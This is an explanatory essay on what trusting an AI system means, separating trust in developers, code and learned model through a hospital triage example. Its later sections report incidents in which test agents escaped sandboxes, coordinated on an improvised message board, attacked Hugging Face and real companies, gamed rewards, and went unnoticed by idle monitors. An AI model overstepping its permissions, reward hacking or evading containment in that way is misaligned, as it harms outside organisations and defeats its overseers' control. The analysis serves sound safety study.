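# What trusting an AI system means: trust in its developers, its code and its learned model

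## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines and programs that do work that usually requires human intelligence, such as reading an X-ray, answering a question in ordinary language or deciding which patient a doctor should see first. People who use an AI system seldom check all of its work, and those with the time and skill to do so would have little need for the system. Users therefore depend on the system and the people who built it, somewhat as they depend on a doctor or a bridge, and many of them call this dependence trust.

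In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) write that a person who claims to trust an AI tool might mean that it performs well, that they would rely on it when unsure, that it is in some way sincere or good, or only that they use it and it influences what they do. Philosophers have distinguished such meanings since the 1980s, mostly in discussing trust between people, and the distinctions are easier to learn from those cases first.

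Trust is usually a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* observes that hardly anyone trusts another person in everything. To adapt an example from *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a patient may trust her physician to prescribe the right drug and have no view on whether he could mend her car. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes the relation slightly differently: A trusts B with C, where C is something A values, such as a child, a secret or her own health. B needs much the same access to look after C as to harm it, so A has to give B some power over C and some discretion in using that power. That discretion is limited, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kindly he meant it. The question of whether someone trusts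 a person or a piece of software is therefore incomplete until it specifies what for.

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that it will do what is needed, whatever one feels about it. People rely on alarm clocks, bus timetables and colleagues they dislike. Reliance does not require certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Holton holds that someone who relies on an event plans on the supposition that it will happen, but may still have doubts. Most philosophers take trust to be a kind of reliance with something added, and they disagree about what is added.

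Baier's test for telling trust from mere reliance is whether a failure can betray us, or at least let us down, rather than only disappoint us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have run late, but he would not have wronged them, because he had made no commitment to them. If he had promised one of them to knock at noon and then not bothered, that neighbour would have had a complaint against him.

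People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier points out that customers with nowhere else to go keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food there. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, without believing that anyone wishes them well.

Many later writers made the test stricter than Baier had. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that they kept "betrayed" and forgot "let down", although much broken trust involves no betrayal. A journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline may reasonably feel annoyed or resentful, but hardly betrayed. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed, because the arrangement called for loyalty. The correction seems right, and it makes the test easier to use, because we can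 ask whether a failure leaves someone with a grievance, however mild, against someone else. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, adds a case of betrayal without disappointment. A counts on B to do X, and B does it only because somebody coerced her. A gets what he was counting on, so he is not disappointed, but if he was trusting B, she has betrayed his trust. The reason B does X does not matter for reliance, but it seems to matter for trust.

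### What trust adds to reliance

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts the main proposals into rational, affective and normative accounts.

On a rational account, A trusts B to do X when A judges that B is likely enough to do it and acts on that judgement. B's reasons for doing X are irrelevant. Someone moving house who reads reviews of several removal firms and books the one with the fewest breakages has trusted the firm in this sense. But she could assess a second-hand van in the same way. Ryan concludes that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same criticism of what it calls "risk-assessment views".

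Adding a self-interested motive does not obviously distinguish trustworthiness from reliability. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to maintain their relationship with us. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

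In affective accounts, which descend from Baier, A trusts B by counting on B's goodwill. For example, a woman who tells a friend about her illness expects him to keep it quiet because he cares about her. If he keeps it quiet only because gossip bores him, his silence does not come from the care she was counting on. Karen Jones added that B should be moved by the very thought that A is counting on him. These accounts explain betrayal well, since A is hurt by finding that B's goodwill was missing.

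Still, relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. People trust strangers to give honest directions without supposing that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster relies heavily on his victim's good nature without trusting the victim. One can stretch "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and similar traits, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones herself came to think that the word then means little more than having some positive motive.

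On a normative account, A expects something *of* B, and doesn't just expect that it will happen. In Katherine Hawley's version, A relies on B to meet a commitment. For example, a father may rely on his daughter's friend to keep a promise to take the daughter home from a party. The friend has promised the father nothing and may not know that he is counting on her. For Hawley, he still trusts the friend, because she has a commitment and he believes that she will meet it, whether from kindness or from fear of a row. If B has no commitment, A can rely on B but has no commitment to trust B to meet. Hawley's partner might come to rely on her to cook every evening, but she never agreed to do so, so he has no reason to feel betrayed when she stops.

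The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes a counterexample from Andrew Kirton. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept their commitment, and he felt betrayed. If his reaction makes sense, people sometimes trust others to break a commitment.

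None of these accounts is generally accepted, and some philosophers have concluded that trust comes in several forms with nothing further in common. For AI, the practical difference between the accounts is what each requires of B. B satisfies a rational account if A can predict its behaviour. Other accounts require B to have goodwill or commitments, and philosophers dispute whether a machine could have either.

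### Trusting a rope

Jones wrote in 1996 that we can trust only things that have wills (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). But climbers speak of trusting a rope, and C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks they mean this literally. On his account, to trust X to do P is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". A person who trusts the rope is disposed both to take for granted that it will hold and to brush aside questions about whether it will. Both dispositions come in degrees, so trust does too, and strong enough evidence can still make the person question the rope.

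Nguyen's account distinguishes trust from reliance in a new way, since a person can rely completely on something she does not yet trust. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies completely on her rope, because nothing else would stop her from hitting the ground if she fell. She has read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she keeps testing hers and telling herself to trust it, which for Nguyen shows that she does not yet. One training method has climbers jump off a little above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them, and then do the same from higher up. They stop thinking about the rope and can give their attention to the climb.

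Nguyen describes a similar experience of his own. After another driver hit him head-on, he relied on other motorists as much as before and would have judged their goodwill the same, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

Nguyen argues that even a rope can betray us, because we stop questioning things in order to build them into our own functioning, as we do with our memory or our hands. The owner of a collapsed bookshelf is annoyed, but a driver whose steering fails reacts much more sharply, because the steering had become part of how she acts. The norms behind her reaction differ from those that attach to promises, and Nguyen does not claim that we can morally blame a rope.

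Nguyen grants that we hold designers to account, but rejects the natural reply that trust in an object is really trust in its manufacturer. A climber wondering about an old rope wants to know whether it will hold after the use and abuse it has had, not what its maker intended. People also trust the ground, which nobody manufactured.

He presents this as one form of trust alongside the agent-directed forms, not as a replacement for them. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and rejects the formula "reliance plus something". On this account, trust is a primitive stance towards people, objects, surroundings and our own senses, and it comes before any justified belief.

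Nguyen's account seems to fit much of our everyday use of technology better than accounts based on goodwill do, since people don't consider whether a calendar app means them well. But it describes a state of mind, and people can stop questioning something too early. The climber who no longer thinks about the rope after a hundred falls and the tourist who never thought about it may be equally unquestioning, but only the climber has good grounds. Nguyen himself distinguishes what trust is from the basis on which someone came to trust.

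### Trust, trustworthiness and trusting behaviour

People also use the word "trust" for two things other than A's attitude. One is trustworthiness, the features of B that make trust in B deserved, whether or not anyone trusts B. The other is trusting behaviour, in which A makes herself dependent on B. The attitude, the trustworthiness and the behaviour can each occur without the others.

Durán and Pozzi use Zholia Alemi as their example of trust in someone untrustworthy. She practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification, until a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients trusted her and acted on that trust. A hypothetical neighbour who had heard her praised, and would have gone to her if he had ever needed a psychiatrist, would have trusted her without acting on it.

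A person can be trustworthy without being trusted. An honest and competent woman may find that nobody accepts her word because of prejudice about her race or sex, a kind of injustice that the philosopher Miranda Fricker has described. Soldiers may surrender, depending on the enemy not to shoot, even though they feel fairly sure that the enemy will. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes this as trusting behaviour combined with an attitude of distrust. If the enemy does shoot, then the enemy was not trustworthy either.

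Alemi's patients need not have been careless, since they had a doctor with a title and a practice, as most patients do. The warrant for trust or reliance is the evidence or other grounds that make it reasonable, and it falls short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is supported by good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. A patient's trust in Alemi could have been justified without being well-grounded.

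Everett and colleagues collect findings that conflict at several points with the sequence psychologists commonly assume, in which people judge a system trustworthy, so come to trust it, and so come to use it. Some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the risks worry them. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their own judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A survey that asks people whether they trust a chatbot therefore does not measure how far they follow its advice, and neither their answers nor their behaviour can establish that the chatbot is trustworthy.

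### Competence and motive

Philosophers focus mostly on goodwill and commitment, but B also has to be able to do X. Ryan imagines a sincere, enthusiastic friend who promises to climb Mount Everest with him but is nowhere near fit enough. One could perhaps trust the friend to keep trying, but hardly to reach the summit.

Competence alone is not enough either, because B can use the same skill for different purposes. B's purposes would matter less if A could watch and correct every step, but past some point, more supervision means less trust. Where B has discretion, A needs some reason to think that B will use the skill for what A wanted.

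In ordinary speech, "trust" covers both concerns. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on studies by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman of the words people use for trust. The words fell into four groups: reliable and capable, which make up what Malle and Ullman call performance trust, and sincere and ethical, which make up moral trust. Wood gives the example of an AI system that guides weapons. It might find and hit enemy vehicles nearly every time but take no account of civilians standing beside them. A system that holds back when civilians are near would strike less dependably but behave better. The question of which system is more trustworthy has no good answer unless it specifies the kind of trust.

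### How an AI system is made

Most of the AI systems at issue today contain a neural network, and how that network is made affects what there is to trust. Suppose, for example, a hospital's emergency department is considering an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A nurse enters the patient's age, main complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, with a line or two of notes. The tool returns a level from one (see at once) to five (can safely wait).

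An outside company makes the tool. Its staff are the developers, a term that covers everyone who designs, trains, releases or runs an AI system. They first collected records of past visits to other hospitals and had experienced doctors mark on each record the level the patient should have had. Then they wrote the training software.

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The patient's details go in as numbers. The first layer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to each sum (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces five numbers, one for each level of urgency, and the network's answer is the level with the highest number.

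The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. For each record the training software compares the network's answer with the doctors' and computes a single number, the loss *L*, which is large when the answer is badly wrong. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

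$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The software goes through all the records many times, repeating this step. Meanwhile, the developers test the network on records they kept out of the training, and they stop training when its results on those records no longer improve. The learned model is the resulting file of numbers.

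The large language models behind chatbots are trained by the same basic procedure on a far larger scale, with billions of weights or more. They are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and then trained further towards answers that get good ratings.

Nobody at the company wrote a rule that chest pain in a man over fifty means level two. The weights may produce that result through thousands of small contributions, or they may encode some other pattern that happened to fit the same records, and the developers cannot simply look up which. Nguyen notes that the people who build machine-learning systems may not understand how those systems work internally, a condition called opacity.

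A learned model needs other software to run. This software converts the nurse's entries into numbers the model can use, does the arithmetic, displays the resulting level, keeps a log and limits which hospital records the tool can reach. Programmers write both this software and the training software as explicit instructions, which together make up the system's code.

The hospital could show the tool's level to the nurse as a suggestion, which she may overrule, or let the tool order the queue and have her step in when something looks wrong. If the tool wrongly puts a sprained ankle at level two, somebody else waits a little longer than they should, but a patient whose heart attack is put at level four may die in the waiting room. The medical director has the company's figures from tests at other hospitals, and has to decide whether to buy the tool and which way to use it. The nurse will have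 to decide whether to go along with it, perhaps a hundred times in a shift.

The patients make no decision about the tool, and a patient who has never heard of it does not, strictly speaking, rely on it, because he makes no assumptions about it. He is still exposed to its errors, and Ryan makes the same point about everyone who is affected by AI without having chosen to give it a task.

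## Developers, code and learned model: three different things to trust

A medical director who says she trusts an AI triage tool may mean that the company is honest and careful, that the software does what its programmers intended, or that the learned model assigns patients the right level of urgency. She could be right about any two of these and wrong about the third, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

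Trusting the developers means expecting them to report their test results honestly, say which kinds of patient they did not test, and repair the faults they find. A company betrays this trust if it hides a bad result, and it lets its customers down if it promised to check for a fault and did so sloppily, even if nobody meant any harm. People outside the company who help to run the system also count as developers, such as the hospital's technicians if they install the tool and decide which records it can access.

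Trusting the code means expecting its explicit instructions to do a specified job on every input they should handle. For example, the software should convert any temperature the nurse enters into the right number for the network, and it should prevent the tool from accessing the psychiatric records. A single wrongly converted temperature is enough to show that the code doesn't meet the first expectation. Programmers can look for such errors by reading the code as well as by running it.

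Trusting the learned model means expecting that, when the code runs it correctly, its outputs will be good enough across the cases it is used on. This is normally a claim about how often they are. If the company claims that the network agrees with experienced doctors on 96% of visits, one bad answer would not refute the claim, but three hundred in a thousand would. A programmer cannot check such a claim by reading the weights, as she might check a short program by reading its instructions.

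| | What trusting it predicts | What would betray or falsify that trust | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They will be honest about the system, keep their commitments and take due care | Concealment, a broken commitment, carelessness | Past conduct, incentives, contracts, inspection by outsiders |
| Code | It will do a specified job on every permitted input | One permitted input on which it does something else | Reading the instructions, tests, attempts to break in, sometimes mathematical proof |
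| Learned model | Its outputs will be good enough, often enough, on the cases it meets | More errors than the claim allows, or an error of a kind the claim rules out | Track record on similar cases, study of the network's inner workings |

The table sorts trust by what is trusted, but trust can also be sorted by situation. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, do this for AI agents, which are learned models running inside software that lets them act, for example by editing files, as well as answer questions. They object that researchers often treat trust in an agent as one measurable property, and ask instead who relies on the agent, how, and which properties have to hold. Suppose an agent writes a small repair to a program. If a programmer reads the repair before accepting it, the repair mainly has to be correct and fit the code around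 it, and she will probably notice if it doesn't. If the agent installs the same repair without review, it matters much more how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone would notice it.

This framework is conceptual, and its inventors have not yet tested it on real projects. It seems compatible with separating trust in the developers, the code and the learned model. If the triage tool orders the queue instead of only showing the nurse a suggestion, the director needs more evidence about the network, and more evidence of the company's honesty would not replace it.

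### The European Union's division

The best-known official division, which differs from this one, is in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented them to the European Commission in April 2019, after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. In comments that AlgorithmWatch published in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a group that included researchers at the University of Basel asked whether the AI, the people behind it, or both should be trustworthy, and whether there was one relation of trust or several.

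According to Ryan, the expert group holds that trustworthiness must extend to the AI technology itself, to the designers and organisations that develop, deploy and use it, and to the socio-technical systems around it. A socio-technical system consists of people, rules and machines that work together, such as an emergency department with its shifts, queue and complaints procedure. Ryan objects to including the technology because he denies that a machine can be trusted at all.

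The expert group's division also covers the conditions in which the tool is used, which the table leaves out. Suppose that a neighbouring hospital closes, arrivals double, and the nurse no longer has time to question the tool's suggestions. Patients may come to harm even though the company, its software and its network are performing exactly as before.

But the group puts the code and the learned model together under "technology", which hides a difference that matters to a buyer. Its requirement of technical robustness and safety covers resilience and security as well as accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Engineers can establish much of the triage tool's security by examining the software, but they can establish its accuracy only by testing the network on new patients. A single good mark for robustness could therefore cover both a secure program and a network that misjudges children.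 The group's 2020 checklist is also a self-assessment by developers and deployers, so an outsider who reads a completed one learns about the code and the model only as far as she can believe the people who filled it in.

### Four things on the boundary

Some parts of an AI system do not obviously belong to the developers, the code or the learned model.

A system prompt is text that developers write and the software places before the user's input, for example to tell a chatbot to decline medical questions. As with code, people write it and anyone with access can read it, but its effect depends on the model's training, whereas an instruction in code has a fixed effect. The developers are therefore responsible for the wording, while the code delivers it and the model determines what happens next. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model's tendency to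 attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the prompt and surrounding software of its public products. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the prompt alone.

Training data is separate from both the code and the model. The triage company could delete all its patient records after training and the tool would run as before. Faults in the data affect patients only through the model's weights. If the doctors who labeled the records rated elderly patients as less urgent than they were, even flawless training software would produce a network that does the same. The resulting errors are faults in the model, and the developers are also at fault if careful people would have caught the pattern. Seeing the data helps an inspector guess where the network will go wrong, but the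 inspector can't be certain, because many different patterns fit the same records.

A reward function is harder to assign to just one of the three. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, software scores each attempt at a task using a rule called the reward function, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The reward function is usually code, and it can run exactly as written yet reward something its programmers did not want. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post whose "updated" time showed a particular date. The interface offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the system that it had no permission to touch, changed the time there, and received a positive reward. The scoring software presumably worked, since the post did show the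 right time. But the developers had not anticipated this route, and training then strengthened the tendency in the model's weights.

Some developers also publish a statement of how their model should behave. The statement is evidence of what they intend, and if they have promised to train towards it, customers can hold them to that promise. But it does not show what the model does. A triage company may sincerely write that its tool errs on the side of caution with chest pain, and the network may still put chest pain at level four. The gap is easiest to see when a company admits to it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the lengths one of its Claude models went to in a test "fall short of ideal behavior". This shows what Anthropic wanted and that its training had not fully achieved it.

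### How each can fail alone

The developers can be untrustworthy even when their code and learned model both work. Suppose the head of the triage company never ran the tests at other hospitals and invented the accuracy figures to win the contract, but his programmers wrote sound software and, by luck, the network is as accurate as he claimed. No patient is worse off, but he has deceived the medical director, and she would be unwise to trust his claims about the next version.

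Now suppose the company is honest and careful and the network is excellent, but the software has a rare fault that a thorough review missed. When two nurses submit their entries at the same instant, the software swaps the results on their screens, so each nurse sees the wrong level even though the network was right about both patients.

Or the company reports its error rate truthfully and the software runs perfectly, but the network assigns level four to a woman whose heart attack symptoms are nausea and jaw pain. The company warned about such errors, and no line of code caused this one.

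These cases show that any two of the three can be sound when the third is not, but they don't show how closely the three go together in practice. A careless company will probably write worse software and train a worse network than a careful one, though how far we can infer a good model from good developers is a further question.

### Adding up the chances of failure

The division also allows some simple arithmetic. Suppose that for each patient the chance of a failure traceable to the developers is 0.5%, the chance of one traceable to the code is 0.1%, and the chance of one traceable to the learned model is 4%. (These figures are invented.) Writing D, C and M for the three kinds of failure, the chance that at least one of them happens has an upper limit:

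$$P(D \text{ or } C \text{ or } M) \le P(D) + P(C) + P(M) = 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.04 = 0.046$$

So the total chance of a failure is at most 4.6%. Among 1,000 patients for whom these chances hold exactly, 5 suffer a developers' failure, 1 a code failure and 40 a model failure. If no patient suffers more than one kind, 46 patients are affected. If some do, adding the three numbers counts them more than once, so fewer than 46 are affected. The number can be as low as 40, if every patient with a developers' or code failure also has a model failure.

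This is why the limit holds even when the failures share causes. A company in a hurry might produce both a software fault and a badly trained network, and the same patients might then suffer from both. For given individual chances, such overlap can only lower the total. The limit doesn't require the failures to be statistically independent, but if they were, the total would be 1 − 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.96, or about 4.58%.

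If the company made its code perfect, the limit would fall only from 4.6% to 4.5%, whereas halving the network's errors would lower it to 2.6%. Most of the risk lies in the network, so a buyer learns very little about the total from evidence about the code, even when that evidence is impressive.

The limit holds only if every failure is on at least one list, so failures caused by a nurse mistyping a pulse or by a power cut would need a list of their own. The sum also counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. A software fault that lets a thief copy every patient's record might happen far less often than a wrong triage level and still do more harm, so the code's small share of the total is no reason to neglect it.

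### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its technical report and a summary on 26 August. On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research reported their findings on how the agents behaved. METR and Redwood are independent research organisations.

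OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards a released model would need. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a given program through a given weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent was to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

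The containment software failed to keep the agents away from the internet or from each other. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service the sandboxes shared. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of their tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags by cheating. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging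 Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI also reports that many agents kept going after they had the right flag because of their beliefs about the scorer, so the two accounts are closer than they sound. On either account, the agents sought a good score by means their developers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few agents that found the message board declined to take part.

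OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they were not running on these evaluations. Nor was the system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its review methods after it knew what to look for.

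According to OpenAI's technical report, other monitoring did raise an alarm when a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had noticed similar activity in late May. When the service broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but its technical report uses "could". Axios wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

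The developers, the code and the learned model therefore all failed. Nothing in the reports suggests that the developers meant to harm Hugging Face; they failed in competence and organisation. They also contributed to the model's behaviour, because some training tasks were broken and rewarded agents for getting around the restrictions. The sum above would count this incident three times, because it belongs on all three lists.

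Containment exists so that harm requires two failures at once, a misbehaving model and a hole in the software around it. Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures gives the chance of both only if they are independent. With the same invented figures, 4% for misbehavior and 0.1% for a hole, that chance would be one in 25,000 runs. If every hole opens in a run where the model is misbehaving, the chance is one in 1,000. OpenAI's agents were searching for holes, so independence was a poor assumption, and a failure rate from ordinary use of the software would have been too low in any case.

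The evidence about the model is better than the evidence about the developers. METR's team worked from about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a shorter summary with the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope. Most of what outsiders know about the idle monitors and the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. These facts are credible because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but it might still leave some out.

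### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that in six of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In these tests, the model's task was also to break into a fictional target and bring back a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

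The Claude models did not have to break through containment to reach the internet, because the people responsible had left the connection open and not checked it. The prompt also gave the models false information about where they were. Anthropic therefore judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

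That fairly describes how the incidents began, but it does not explain everything the models did afterwards. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack unprompted.

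Anthropic warns that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison. It was also classifying its own failure, and was still discussing an outside review with METR. Even so, the misconfiguration seems a poor explanation of why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Closing the internet connection would make the next test safer for any model. A business that gives an agent internet access on purpose can't use that fix, and would depend much more on the model to stop.

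## Can an AI system itself be trusted, or only the people behind it?

A business that gives an AI agent internet access and counts on it to leave other people's computers alone is relying on the agent. Many people would say that the business also trusts it. Ryan argues that people can trust the company that made an AI system but cannot trust the system itself, however well it performs. Some philosophers agree with him, and others have proposed kinds of trust that would apply to a machine.

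### Ryan's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect them to act out of goodwill, or to meet a commitment for which they are answerable.
2. An AI system has no goodwill.
3. An AI system is not answerable for any commitment.
4. So people can rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.

Ryan grants that AI meets the other usual conditions of trust. People can be confident in a system and believe it is competent, and they are vulnerable to its mistakes.

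He thinks AI lacks goodwill because goodwill requires feelings. The affective account requires a trusted party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. A system that consciously feels nothing can't be moved in this way, and its decisions don't matter to it, even if it does everything a caring person would do.

The premise about commitments comes from the normative account. On that account, the person we trust understands what we expect, can decide whether to do it, and deserves blame if she lets us down without good reason. To illustrate a good reason, Ryan imagines a friend who asks him to keep a secret, which is that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Ryan would be right to tell the police, though the friend might well feel betrayed. Ryan thinks an AI system cannot take responsibility for such a choice.

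He also discusses Herman Tavani's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani imagines that his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He tells the robot to drive through a red light, but it refuses, then resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no alternative.

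The rational account of trust requires neither goodwill nor answerability, so Ryan has to show that it describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an argument from Onora O'Neill. People sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before, so they can trust without a good record. Competent people with the same evidence should also judge someone's reliability similarly, yet one may trust her and another may not. This shows that trust can go beyond prediction, but not that a person who trusts someone purely on her record isn't really trusting her. To show that, Ryan relies on the claim that the rational account can't accommodate betrayal. Anyone who agrees with Nguyen that climbers literally trust their ropes will reject the first premise, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

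On this argument, an AI system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number has no colour. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that this goes further than calling AI systems untrustworthy in the way a spiteful person is. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Union's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

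Ryan also argues that calling an AI system trustworthy makes it sound more reasonable for a company to blame the system, because it implies that the system could take the blame. Companies have always had to answer for the safety of their products, Ryan says, so if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer can't excuse itself by pointing to the car's autonomy. This is a reply to Andreas Matthias, who claimed in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Durán and Pozzi report a similar warning from Joanna Bryson, who expects malicious companies to blame their software's autonomy or consciousness when it does harm.

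This second argument could be right even if the first is wrong, since it might be unwise to speak of trusting AI even if people can trust it. There is some evidence that responsibility does shift. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated drone strike, in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system had helped them. But the experiment studied users, not companies, and it varied whether people had an AI system's help, not whether anyone called the system trustworthy. It makes Ryan's worry plausible but doesn't show that talk of trust causes the shift.

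### Two triage companies

Two imaginary companies make the rival views easier to compare. The careful company tested its triage tool thoroughly, reported the results truthfully and took every reasonable precaution. Its network still assigns some heart attacks to level four, in a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed. The fraudulent company, from the earlier example, invented accuracy figures that happened to be right.

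Ryan can deal with the fraudulent company easily. The medical director relied on the tool, which worked, and trusted the company, which deceived her.

The careful company is a harder case for Ryan. He writes that when an AI system harms a user, its developers or users have breached that user's trust by failing to put adequate procedures in place, but this company did put them in place. He also insists that somebody must be responsible even when a system behaves differently from how its makers designed it. He could therefore say that the company betrayed nobody but still owes the patients compensation and a repaired tool. That seems sensible, but it means that responsibility for AI doesn't always follow from broken trust.

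### Trusting the people behind the tool

Margit Sutrop agrees that we can trust only people and institutions, but she reads everyday speech more generously than Ryan does. According to Durán and Pozzi, she holds that people who speak of trusting AI really mean that they trust those who develop, deploy and use it. This is the reductive view. On Sutrop's reading, a director who says she trusts the tool is speaking loosely about the company and isn't confused about what machines are.

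The reductive view has considerable merit. A patient who takes a new drug usually knows little about its chemistry and, if asked why he trusts it, will probably mention his doctor or the regulator. Most people know even less about neural networks. The reductive view also means that complaints go to people who can answer them.

Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do, and the careful company is an example. The director trusted the company's staff, and they did everything she trusted them to do, but patients still came to harm. How can defenders of the reductive view respond?

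It could say that no trust was misplaced, because the director rightly trusted the company and merely relied on the network, which disappointed her. This is consistent, but her trust in the company was then only part of what she meant when she said she trusted the tool. She also meant that it would catch heart attacks.

Alternatively, the company may have promised a result as well as an effort. A roofer who guarantees that a roof will stay dry breaks his word if it leaks, however carefully he worked. Likewise, if the triage company guaranteed a certain accuracy and the network fell short of it, the director has a fair complaint against the people behind it, even though they were honest. This argument applies only where there is a guarantee, and a prudent company would not promise that its network will never miss a heart attack.

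Defenders of the reductive view can also point out that the director can still trust the company to admit the error, warn other hospitals and retrain the network. That trust matters a great deal, but she can't use it to decide whether to switch the tool off tonight. However trustworthy the company is, she needs to know how often the network misses heart attacks.

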